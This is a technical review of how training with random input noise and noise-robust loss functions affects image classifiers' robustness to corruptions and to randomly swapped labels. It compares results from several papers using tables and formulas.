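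An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, objected that the penalty from input noise is related to the usual regularisation penalties but distinct, because it includes a residual term. This difference matters most when a network fits poorly, since its residuals don't average out. An's simulations still supported training with input noise, which improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, while noise on the weights helped only in classification.

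The formula also predicts which protections should transfer. The type of noise enters only through its variance, so training on uniform noise should have nearly the same effect as training on Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. If the errors are correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the slope penalty becomes

$$\nabla f(x)^{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(x)$$

which penalises slopes only in the directions that the noise takes. Independent pixel noise spreads its effect thinly over all directions. On a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image 5.5 units in one direction. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same total length, but typically moves the image only 0.1 in that direction. Training on it therefore gives little reason to ignore changes in brightness.

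All this requires small noise with finite variance. Unclipped alpha-stable noise with α below 2 has infinite variance, so the slope penalty is infinite wherever the slope isn't zero, and the formula is uninformative. Clipping makes the variance finite, but a clipped Cauchy error can still be large enough to turn a grey pixel black. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, avoid the small-noise expansion by linking Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, the function that describes how heat spreads. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise blurs it in the same way, however strong the noise is. That argument applies only to Gaussian noise, so experiments are needed to find out whether heavy-tailed training noise helps.

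### Training on Cauchy noise

Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu ran such an experiment in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*. They used two image datasets and two small time-series datasets, with a different network for each dataset.

| Data | Training and test examples | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 and 10,000 | Three fully connected layers, three units in each |
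| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 50,000 and 10,000 | 20-layer residual network |
| ECG200, normal heartbeats or heart attacks | 100 and 100 | 13-layer VGG network |
| LIBRAS, hand movements in Brazilian sign language | 90 and 90 | LSTM, a network for sequences, with 128 units |

They made ten noisy copies of each training set and added the clean original. All ten copies used the same value of α, which was 2 (Gaussian), 1.9, 1.5, 1.3, 1 (Cauchy), 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the experiment. In another version, which they call multiple noise, they made two noisy copies for each of the six values from 2 to 0.9. They repeated every experiment five times and tested the networks on clean data and on noise with a range of α.

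Averaged over those tests, Cauchy training improved accuracy over Gaussian training by 0.65% on MNIST, 7.9% on CIFAR-10, 7.6% on ECG200 and 15.7% on LIBRAS. Much of the test noise was itself heavy-tailed, so this comparison favours heavy-tailed training. The time-series test sets are also tiny. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 examples is 4 percentage points.

CIFAR-10-C is a fairer test because it contains ordinary corruptions such as blur and weather effects. The table gives the accuracies on the whole benchmark and on four of its corruptions.

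| Training data | Average | Impulse noise | Spatter | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.5% | 49.1% | 67.4% | 66.9% | 33.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.3% | 63.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% | 58.3% |
| Several values of α | 68.5% | 74.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 65.5% |
| Cauchy noise | 68.9% | 75.6% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.6% |

Training with Cauchy noise beat training with Gaussian noise by 3.6 points on average. The gain was largest for impulse noise, which resembles clipped Cauchy noise, but it also appeared for spatter and blur. Compared with clean training, Gaussian training lowered accuracy under defocus blur by about two points, while Cauchy training raised it by 2.5.

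The results on MNIST-C, the corresponding benchmark for digits, are less favourable to Cauchy noise. Training with it gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, barely above the 45.6% for Gaussian noise and below the 51.5% for multiple noise. Training on large isolated errors evidently does little to help a network handle changes in digit size, since the Cauchy-trained network was right 23.5% of the time on that test, compared with 27.2% after clean training and 30.5% after Gaussian training.

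These results have several weaknesses. The MNIST network passes 784 pixel values through a layer of only three units, which explains why even its clean-trained version averages only 42.6% on MNIST-C. Yuan and colleagues also tried layers of 10 and 100 units and report the same conclusions. For each α, they plot the results at the dispersion that worked best. If they chose it by test accuracy, the reported scores are too high, though this applies to Gaussian noise as well. The noisy training sets were 11 or 13 times as large as the clean one, so some of the advantage over clean training may come from longer training.

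The strength of the noise is also hard to reproduce. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists dispersions from 0.021 to 0.35. Under its own definition, in which Gaussian noise has variance 2γ, the weakest Gaussian noise would have a standard deviation of 0.2. But 0.021 is 0.03 divided by √2, and the other limits follow the same pattern. This suggests that the experimenters set the scale *c* rather than the dispersion, which would give the weakest Gaussian noise a standard deviation of only 0.03.

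Yuan and colleagues suggest that training with heavy-tailed noise removes redundant features, because it left more weights close to zero. On CIFAR-10, 59% of the weights were within 0.01 of zero after Cauchy training and 52% after Gaussian training. But on MNIST, the Cauchy-trained network had the most near-zero weights and scored five points below the one trained on multiple noise, so the number of near-zero weights is at best a rough indicator of robustness.

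### Single noises and mixtures

Siedel and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images corrupted with noise drawn from Lp balls. Some networks received one type of noise, and others received a mixture, with a type and strength drawn at random for each group of eight images. Mixture C2 combines L0 noise, which sets up to 12% of the values to 0 or 1, L2 noise of radius up to 5, and L∞ (uniform) noise of half-width up to 0.15. C1 uses nine values of p over the same range of strengths, and C3 uses the same nine at the weaker half of the range.

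Their test contains 19 corruptions, four of them pixel noise. The score they call mCE is a plain average error, so it is not comparable with scores divided by AlexNet's error. They also report the average for the 15 corruptions that are not noise, and the average for the other four can be calculated from these two figures. The table gives the errors of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

| Training noise | Clean error | All 19 corruptions | Four noises | Other 15 |
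|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 51.3% | 70.6% | 46.2% |
| L∞, half-width 0.02 | 25.1% | 48.6% | 60.5% | 45.5% |
| L∞, half-width 0.04 | 28.9% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| L2, radius 1 | 24.8% | 48.9% | 61.0% | 45.7% |
| L2, radius 2.5 | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% |
| L0.5, stronger setting | 26.4% | 43.1% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Mixture C2 | 26.0% | 39.3% | 30.2% | 41.8% |

Training with uniform noise of half-width 0.04 lowered the average error from 51.3% to 47.7%, but only because the error under noise fell by 20 points. The error under the other corruptions rose by almost one point, and the clean error rose by nearly six. The network trained without noise would do better on images affected by fog and motion blur.

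A rise of one point could be chance, since Siedel and colleagues don't report repeated training runs and recommend them for future work. The pattern across noise types is more convincing. For L1, L2, L50 and L∞ noise, the stronger of two settings gave a higher error on the other 15 corruptions than the weaker one. L0.5 noise is an exception, since its stronger setting improved both columns. Uniform noise of half-width 0.04 raised the error on the other 15 corruptions by 2.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over all three networks.

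The network trained on uniform noise of half-width 0.04 has a smaller absolute drop on the other 15 corruptions, 18 points instead of 23, only because its clean error rose. The smaller drop therefore does not show that the network is more robust.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from earlier work, in which training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to that noise but less robust to fog and low contrast. This would make sense if training on independent noise mainly makes a network ignore fine detail. Fog and low contrast make detail fainter without removing it, so a network that has learned to discount faint detail may lose information it needs.

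The mixture C2 avoided most of these drawbacks. It reduced the error under noise to 30% and the error under the other corruptions by more than four points, and it lowered clean accuracy less than the stronger uniform noise did. Some of the improvement under noise probably arises because L0 noise is much like the impulse noise in the benchmark, but that similarity doesn't explain the gain on blur and weather. The mixtures vary both the type and the strength of the noise, whereas each single-noise network was trained at one setting, so the experiment can't show which kind of variation helped.

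The benefit was smaller on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, C2 lowered the average error by 2.8 points and the error on the other 15 corruptions by 0.7 points. Training on a single noise never lowered either error by as much as one point. C3 gave nearly the same gains as C2 and slightly improved clean accuracy.

### Transfer between p-norms

Siedel and colleagues found that training on noise from any p-norm with p above 0 gave good protection against noise from every other p-norm with p above 0. They had expected each network to do best on the p-norm it had trained on, but training on L0.5 or L1 noise protected better against L∞ noise than training on L∞ noise did. But training on L0 noise protected mainly against L0 noise, and no other training protected well against it.

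Siedel and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since noise from balls with similar p often lands in the same region around an image, whereas L0 noise almost never lands inside an L2 ball. The small-noise formula also helps explain it, because an L1 radius of 100 and an L2 radius of 2.5 both correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.045 per value. Networks trained on these two noises have almost the same clean error (29.1% and 29.0%) and similar errors under the four test noises (43% and 46%). The formula does not cover L0 noise, which makes a few very large changes.

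Uniform noise fits this account less well. With a half-width of 0.04, its standard deviation is only 0.023, yet it reduced clean accuracy as much as the L2 noise twice as strong. Variance alone therefore doesn't determine what a network learns from noise.

### The imperceptible corruption error

Siedel and colleagues also turn their tests with six barely visible noises into a score. If *E*ᵢ is the error under the *i*-th of *n* such noises, the imperceptible corruption error is

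$$\mathrm{iCE}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(E_i-E_{\text{clean}})}{n\,E_{\text{clean}}}$$

which is the average rise in error as a share of clean error. For the ordinarily trained DenseNet, the score was 17.2% on CIFAR-10, 12.4% on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, training with any of the noises except L0 removed this weakness, bringing the score to within about one percentage point of zero. Some of these scores were slightly negative, meaning the network made fewer errors on faintly noisy images than on clean ones. L0 training only reduced the score to about 8%.

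General augmentation methods did not remove the weakness. RandAugment and TrivialAugment, which apply randomly chosen image transformations such as rotations and colour changes, both improved accuracy on clean images and on images with blur or weather effects. Their scores on CIFAR-100 were still 9.6% and 9.0%. A network trained with only these methods could handle fog well but still make additional mistakes because of noise too faint to see.

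Dividing by clean error can mislead, however. On CIFAR-10, RandAugment had a worse score than ordinary training (19.0% against 17.2%), even though the noise added slightly less error to its network (0.87 percentage points against 0.92). Its score was worse only because its clean error was lower (4.6% against 5.4%).

### Augmentation without noise, and learned noise

A training method can protect against pixel noise without using it. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) passes an image through several short chains of simple transformations and blends the results into a weighted average. Blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas one long chain can quickly ruin it. A consistency loss then penalises the network for giving different class probabilities to differently altered versions of the same image. The method relies on varied augmentations because networks often memorise fixed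 ones.

The next table compares AugMix, TrivialAugment and the noise mixture C2, again for Siedel and colleagues' DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Clean error | Four noises | Other 15 corruptions | iCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 70.6% | 46.2% | 12.4% |
| C2 | 26.0% | 30.2% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| AugMix | 23.3% | 45.6% | 35.9% | 3.6% |
| AugMix and C2 | 25.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 1.2% |
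| TrivialAugment | 20.0% | 55.1% | 33.3% | 9.0% |
| TrivialAugment and C2 | 22.4% | 27.5% | 37.4% | 1.4% |

AugMix reduced error under noise by 25 points without any pixel noise in training, and clean accuracy barely fell. Training with noise still protected much better against noise, but AugMix did better on everything else. Adding C2 to AugMix left error on the other 15 corruptions unchanged. Adding it to TrivialAugment lowered the overall average error but raised error on the other 15 by four points, so that combination is worthwhile only if noise is common enough in use.

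The same methods also help on larger photographs. On ImageNet-C, Benz and colleagues report an average accuracy of 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 48.3% with AugMix and 58.1% with AugMix and DeepAugment together. They also improved accuracy without retraining by adjusting batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages computed during training. Corruption shifts those signals, so they recomputed the averages from 32 unlabelled images with the test corruption. This raised the ordinary network to 48.7%, slightly above AugMix, and the most robust of the three to 63.3%. The adjustment works only when the corruption stays the same long enough to collect such images, as bad weather often does for a car.

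Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training with carefully tuned levels of Gaussian noise and speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness, generalised well to unseen corruptions and matched the previous best ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich, by contrast, had found that brief fine-tuning with uniform noise raised the error on the same benchmark.

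Tuning and longer training may account for the difference. ImageNet-C also favours noise training because many of its corruptions resemble noise. Gains on such corruptions alone can raise the average considerably, as they did in Siedel and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with noise distributions learned to cause as many classification errors as possible, with the noise drawn independently for each pixel. Training the classifier against these distributions improved the results further. Because the method optimizes the distribution rather than the perturbation of each image, the noise each image receives is still random. In the overlap study by Laugros and colleagues, where this method is called ANT, it helped far more against noise, blur and pixelation than against the other corruptions.

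### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation of each image, and the evidence on how it compares with training on random perturbations appears to conflict. Gulshad and Smeulders trained networks on clean images first and then on both clean and randomly altered versions. They report that these networks performed better than adversarially trained ones on clean, naturally altered and even adversarial images. Their method was also faster, because their version of adversarial training needs ten extra gradient steps per update. Training on occlusions, elastic distortions or waves worked better than training on Gaussian noise.

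Preble and colleagues found that adversarial training protected a network against attacks better than specially shaped internal noise did. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps, the adversarially trained network had 74% accuracy and the network with internal noise had 57%.

Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the disagreement. The attack in Gulshad and Smeulders's tests lowered a standard network's accuracy by only about 10 points. Preble and colleagues used much stronger attacks, and an undefended network got nothing right at a strength somewhat higher than the one compared here. Training on random perturbations may be enough against a mild attack but not a strong one. For random noise and blur, the case for the extra computation that adversarial training requires is weak.

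### Noise inside the network

Preble and colleagues' experiments with internal noise directly test whether the direction of noise matters. They show a trained network clean and altered versions of the same images and record how the signals in an early layer differ. They then add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those differences to that layer, and retrain only the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they use noise with the same total variance spread equally across all directions. The table gives accuracies on clothing images under fairly strong alterations.

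| Alteration in the test | Noise shaped to the alteration | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 69% | 57% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Changed contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |

Unstructured noise helped somewhat against impulse noise, hardly at all against rotation, and lowered average accuracy under changed contrast. Shaped noise helped against all three, but not against elastic distortion. These results fit the covariance formula, in which training flattens the network's output only in the directions in which the noise varies.

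Noise shaped to match Gaussian corruption worked almost as well against impulse corruption, and vice versa, because both push the network's internal signals in similar directions. Noise shaped to match snow also helped against changes in brightness. Most other pairs showed little or no shared protection.

Noise shaped to Gaussian-corrupted images protected against a strong version of PGD about as well as noise shaped to the attack itself. For a weak attack, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian-shaped noise and 72% with the attack-shaped noise. For a strong attack, it was 33% and 25%. Protection from random noise can therefore extend to some worst-case perturbations even when it does not extend to rotation.

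The method needs matching clean and altered versions of the same images, which is a practical drawback. Anyone who has those could also train on the altered images directly. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept.

### Training on images that are mostly noise

Augmentation normally keeps the training images recognisable, but Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) removed almost all of the image content in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They replaced each pixel, with probability *p*, by a random value between 0 and 1, kept the labels correct, and tested on clean images. They used networks with three hidden layers of 128 units and repeated the training with 100 sets of noise at each *p*.

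When noise replaces three quarters of the pixels, a person can hardly recognise the images. At that noise level, the networks still correctly classified 80 to 90% of clean MNIST digits and 70 to 80% of the images in two similar collections, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. Accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing even when noise replaced more than 90% of the pixels, and fell to 10% only as *p* approached 1.

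This is possible because the noise averages out over many images. Suppose a certain pixel is always white (1) in one class and always black (0) in another. With *p* = 0.9, its average after corruption is 0.55 in the first class and 0.45 in the second. The difference can't be seen in a single image, but each class has about 5,400 training images, so each average has a standard error of only 0.004, far smaller than the gap of 0.10.

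Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that a very wide network uses such averages when the noise is heavy. If the images were pure noise, they would all be interchangeable, so the network could not treat one differently from another. A faint remaining signal changes this only slightly, and to a first approximation the network responds to it only through the average of each class. For a test image *x*, it chooses the class *i* with the largest value of

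$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k-\bar{x}_k)$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ is the average of pixel *k* over the clean training images of class *i*, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all of them. This is a nearest-class-mean or centroid classifier, which compares the image with one template per class. The rule is the same whatever the network's depth.

The signal-to-noise ratio of the network's output grows as

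$$(1-p)^2\,d\,\frac{N}{C}$$

for *N* training images in *C* classes. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts this ratio to about a eleventh, so the network would need roughly eleven times as many images to compensate. In experiments at *p* = 0.97, the ratio rose almost exactly in proportion to *N* times *d*, with a fitted exponent of 1.03 where the theory gives 1.

Trained networks closely matched the centroid rule above *p* = 0.9 but began to depart from it below that. The test used simple, centred images whose class averages are informative. An average photograph of a dog is close to a grey blur, so the same training would probably do much worse on ImageNet. The theory also requires noise with a finite mean and variance, which excludes unclipped Cauchy noise.

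Tahmassebpur and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy images protects a network against noise in use, which is different from tolerating bad training data. They corrupted the training and test images separately, and accuracy at a given test noise level was highest when the training level was about the same. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Siedel and colleagues, in which networks trained on one noise became too specialised in its type and strength. When the test level was unknown, training with about 65% of the pixels replaced gave the best average accuracy on MNIST. That average weights every test level from 0 to 100% equally, so 65% would be far too much training noise for a camera whose images are usually clean.

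### Large pretrained models

The robustness of large models to noise is harder to explain, because it may come from more data, a bigger network or the augmentation. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) combined all three and set an early record on ImageNet-C. They trained a teacher network on labelled ImageNet photographs and used it to label 300 million others. A larger student network then learned from both sets under heavy augmentation, and they repeated the process with the student as the new teacher. The "noise" in the method's name refers to RandAugment and to randomly switching off units and layers during training, not to random pixel errors.

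The final network had an mCE of 28.3 on the usual scale, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. A network of the same design scored 42.5 without the additional images and self-training, so size alone does not explain the result. Training on a huge collection of photographs did not guarantee a low mCE either. At the smaller of two image sizes, a different network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 45.7, little better than the 47.5 of Xie and colleagues' network without additional data, while their full method reached 30.0. Their method raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points and accuracy on corrupted images by about 11, which suggests that it protects against corruption beyond improving accuracy in general.

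SwordBench's results for CLIP show that noise can still degrade later models trained on images from the web. When such a model does well on noisy images, it may be because its training data included noisy images, rather than because robustness to one corruption transferred to another.

Preble and colleagues made a small start on separating the two by fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with shaped noise added after its first block. The noise could improve robustness to attacks, but they did not test other alterations or transfer between them. A clear answer for random noise would require controlling the pretraining images, for example by pretraining two copies of a model, one without noisy images, and comparing them on the same noise.

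## How do training methods compare when labels are swapped at random?

When labels are swapped at random and evenly across classes, a well-chosen loss function can preserve much of a network's accuracy even if half the training labels are wrong. Ordinary training loses far more accuracy by its last epoch. The loss function's advantage often shrinks when some classes or images are more likely to be mislabelled than others, and human labelling mistakes do more damage than the same number of uniform swaps.

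### Rules for swapping labels

A transition matrix *T* describes any swap rule that depends only on an example's true class. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class *i* ends up with label *j*. For uniform swaps among *K* classes,

$$T_{ii}=1-\eta,\qquad T_{ij}=\frac{\eta}{K-1}\quad(j\neq i)$$

This rule always picks a wrong class. Under another common rule, the experimenter replaces a share *p* of the labels with a class drawn from all *K*, so one draw in *K* restores the correct label. The share of wrong labels is then

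$$\eta=\frac{p\,(K-1)}{K}$$

When replacement labels are drawn from all classes, including the correct one, a nominal swap rate of 50% makes 45% of labels wrong with ten classes and 25% with two. *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation* (Leeney, Handley and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with ten classes, so its nominal 60% means 54% wrong labels, whereas *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) draws only from the wrong classes.

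Class-dependent swaps have unequal entries in *T*. In one experiment, Leeney and colleagues relabel trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, cats as dogs and deer as horses, each with probability η. This affects only four of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, so an η of 40% makes 16% of all labels wrong.

If the chance of a swap depends on the individual image, no single matrix can describe the swaps. Horváth and colleagues create an extreme case by relabelling the examples with the largest gradients in a separately trained network, which would change its weights most. Human mistakes also depend on the image, since a blurred photo of a cat is easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

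An experimenter can also exchange the labels of two examples from different classes, which leaves the class totals unchanged. This matters when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, about 200 labels will be wrong, but about 80 of the sick patients will keep the correct label. Exchanging labels between the 100 sick patients and 100 healthy ones also makes 200 labels wrong, but leaves no sick patient correctly labeled.

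### Why a network can learn from mostly wrong labels

A network can learn the true class as long as that class remains the most frequent label among similar inputs. Under uniform swaps, the most probable class stays the most frequent label if η, the fraction of wrong labels, is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, and it also applies to choosing checkpoints with noisy validation labels.

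Class-dependent swaps can change the most frequent label at a much lower swap rate. If images of a certain kind show class A 55% of the time and class B otherwise, relabelling 20% of class A as B leaves 44% of them labelled A and 56% labelled B.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks on MNIST digits after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The random labels were drawn from all ten classes, so at 100 to 1 the true class had only 10.9% of the labels, against 9.9% for each other class. A network with four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, classified about 40% correctly.

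The added examples were copies of the same images. Counting the labels of a single image would not reveal its class, because the true label appears on average only one more time than each other label, while each count typically varies by about three. The network therefore has to combine evidence from many similar images. In a check on a smaller set, adding different images instead of copies gave essentially the same accuracy.

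Combining such weak evidence takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The training set grew from about 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. This is close to the growth expected from simple averaging. With α random labels per correct one, the true class's expected share of the labels exceeds each wrong class's by 1/(1 + α), and detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many examples. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one should therefore require about 21 times as many examples, or (51/11)².

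The experimenters kept every correct label and added wrong ones, whereas ordinary swaps replace correct labels. In a fixed set of 60,000 images, a 100-to-1 mixture would leave only about 600 guaranteed correct labels, far fewer than the 10,000 needed at 50 to 1. The 70% accuracy on ImageNet with five random labels per correct one is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most likely classes.

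The experimenters also biased the wrong labels towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform swaps until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the true one.

### Memorisation

A large network can also learn each wrong label individually (memorisation). This usually happens late in training, and the gradient of cross-entropy helps explain why. If the network gives the recorded label a probability *p*, the example pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the network has learned to give correct labels a probability of 99% and wrong ones 1%. Each correct example now pushes with a strength of 0.01 and each wrong one with 0.99, so the wrong labels supply 92% of the total push.

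Horváth and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by counting how many mislabelled training images the final network assigned to their wrong labels. Targeted swaps change the labels of the examples with the largest gradients.

| Swapped labels | Accuracy, last epoch | Accuracy, best epoch | Wrong labels learned by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.8% | – |
| 10%, uniform | 87.8% | 88.8% | 60% |
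| 25%, uniform | 77.7% | 84.8% | 56% |
| 10%, targeted | 86.6% | 86.9% | 97% |
| 25%, targeted | 74.9% | 81.6% | 94% |

With 25% of labels wrong, the network's accuracy fell by about seven points between its best epoch and its last. Horváth and colleagues chose the best epoch by test accuracy, so that epoch's accuracy is an upper limit. Most of the memorisation happened as the learning rate fell. A low learning rate makes each update small, which probably lets the network fit individual examples without disrupting its fit to the others.

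Batch size, the number of examples averaged over in each update, matters for a similar reason. In the 2017 experiments, larger batches made a small network more robust on MNIST because the effects of random labels mostly cancelled out within a batch. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer lowered accuracy.

### Losses with a constant total

A loss is symmetric if its values for all *K* possible labels add up to the same constant *C*, whatever the network predicts:

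$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(f(x),k)=C$$

Aritra Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2017 that uniform swaps do not change which network minimises the expected value of such a loss. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, set out the argument. Under uniform swaps, an example of class *y* has the expected loss

$$(1-\eta)L(f(x),y)+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}L(f(x),k)$$

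The sum over the wrong classes equals *C* minus the loss for the true class. Substituting this and averaging over all examples gives

$$R_\eta(f)=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)R(f)+\frac{\eta\,C}{K-1}$$

where *R* is the expected loss with correct labels and $R_\eta$ is the expected loss with swapped ones. The swaps multiply the loss by a fixed factor and add a constant. If η is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, the factor is positive, so the network with the lowest loss on swapped labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones.

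Absolute error, usually written 1 − *p* for a label with predicted probability *p*, is symmetric because the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so its values over all *K* labels add up to *K* − 1. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a clean loss of 0.1 becomes 0.46 and a clean loss of 0.2 becomes 0.51, so the two losses stay in the same order.

Cross-entropy, −ln *p*, is not symmetric. Its total over ten labels is 23.0 if the network gives every class 10%, but 41.5 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. Label swaps can therefore reverse which of two networks has the lower cross-entropy. Suppose network A is always right and gives its answer a probability of 91%, while network B is right 95% of the time and gives its answer 60%. A has the lower cross-entropy with correct labels (0.09 against 0.64), but B has the lower one when 40% of labels are swapped (η = 0.4; 1.62 against 1.90),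 because A's confidence gives it a large loss on each swapped label.

Cross-entropy can still lead to correct answers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising it gives each label the probability with which it occurs, and the true class is still the most frequent. The symmetry result adds a guarantee for networks that are too limited to reach that minimum. But it concerns the expected loss, so it does not rule out memorisation of a finite training set. Under absolute error, as under cross-entropy, a network that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, has a training loss of zero.

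### Why absolute error trains badly

In practice, much of the protection comes from how strongly each example pushes on the network. Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p^q)/q$, lies between cross-entropy (as *q* approaches 0) and absolute error (*q* = 1). The unhinged loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues uses the network's raw class scores $z_k$ and is linear in them:

$$L(z,y)=-z_y+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k$$

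The table shows how strongly an example raises the score of its recorded label, depending on the probability the network already gives that label.

| Loss, ten classes | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Absolute error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Unhinged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

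Absolute error gives almost no weight to labels that the network assigns a very low probability. This reduces the effect of wrong labels late in training, but also that of correct labels at the start. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 1%, so every example starts with a weight of only about 0.01. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, training with absolute error gave 16.7% accuracy on correct labels, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy.

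The unhinged loss limits the effect of wrong labels because correctly labeled examples keep their full influence on training after the network has learned them. If 10% of labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples never supply more than 10% of the total influence. However, the loss has no lower limit and the scores could grow forever, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale each score vector to length 1.

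They obtain this loss by symmetrising cross-entropy. From any loss, they subtract its average over all labels:

$$L^{\text{sym}}(z,y)=L(z,y)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(z,k)$$

The result always sums to zero over the labels, so it is symmetric. Another loss, α-MAE, mixes the unhinged loss with absolute error, and α controls the share of each.

### Comparisons under uniform swaps

Jana and Ghosh train with S-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between two probability distributions. The family contains the β-divergences that they had used against outliers in regression. Apart from a constant, their loss for an example with label *y* is

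$$\frac1A\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j^{1+\beta}-\frac{1+\beta}{B}\,p_y^{B}\Big)$$

with *A* = 1 + λ(1 − β) and *B* = β − λ(1 − β). It is not symmetric, but its total over all labels stays within fixed limits, which bounds the harm from swaps. If the total varies by at most *D*, the network that minimises the noisy loss has a clean expected loss at most

$$\frac{\eta}{K-1-K\eta}\,D$$

above the lowest possible. For ten classes, the factor in front of *D* is 0.125 at η = 0.5 and 0.8 at η = 0.8. Cross-entropy gets no such guarantee, since its total has no upper limit.

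The experiments used small networks and three image sets, with η from 0.1 to 0.5. Accuracy was measured on correctly labelled images by cross-validation. The table gives results for η = 0.5, except in the last column, which is for CIFAR-10 without swaps. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. Trimmed cross-entropy ignores the 20% of examples with the largest losses.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, no swaps |
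|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 95.9% | 71.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed cross-entropy | 62.0% | 63.3% | 38.2% | 66.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 | 95.1% | 83.4% | 40.7% | 55.9% |
| rSDNet, β = 0, λ = −0.7 | 95.0% | 83.4% | 46.3% | 56.5% |
| rSDNet, β = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 94.5% | 84.4% | 44.8% | 66.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy fell from 88.9% without swaps to about 62% with them, so several of these losses helped greatly. The best loss depended on the dataset. Absolute error did best on the easy digits but never did better than guessing on CIFAR-10, even with correct labels.

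Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoided that failure with the same loss, reaching 88.8% accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They used a different network and optimiser and tuned the weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training with absolute error on ten classes therefore seems possible but sensitive to such choices.

The two middle rows of the table are useful for judging small differences. When β = 0, the first sum in the rSDNet loss is always 1, so the loss is generalised cross-entropy with *q* = −λ, up to a constant and a scale factor. The optimiser that Jana and Ghosh used largely cancels the scale factor. The two rows should therefore agree, and they do on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but they differ by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10. The last row leads generalised cross-entropy by four points under swaps, which is less than that difference, and by ten points on correct labels,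 which is more convincing.

Jana and Ghosh also tried about 30 settings of their own loss and at most four of any other, which gave their method more chances to produce a high score. They recommend a range of settings based on both these results and theory.

Trimming has a different weakness because it discards hard examples even when their labels are correct. With 20% trimming, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 86.3% when 20% of labels were wrong but 30.9% when all labels were correct.

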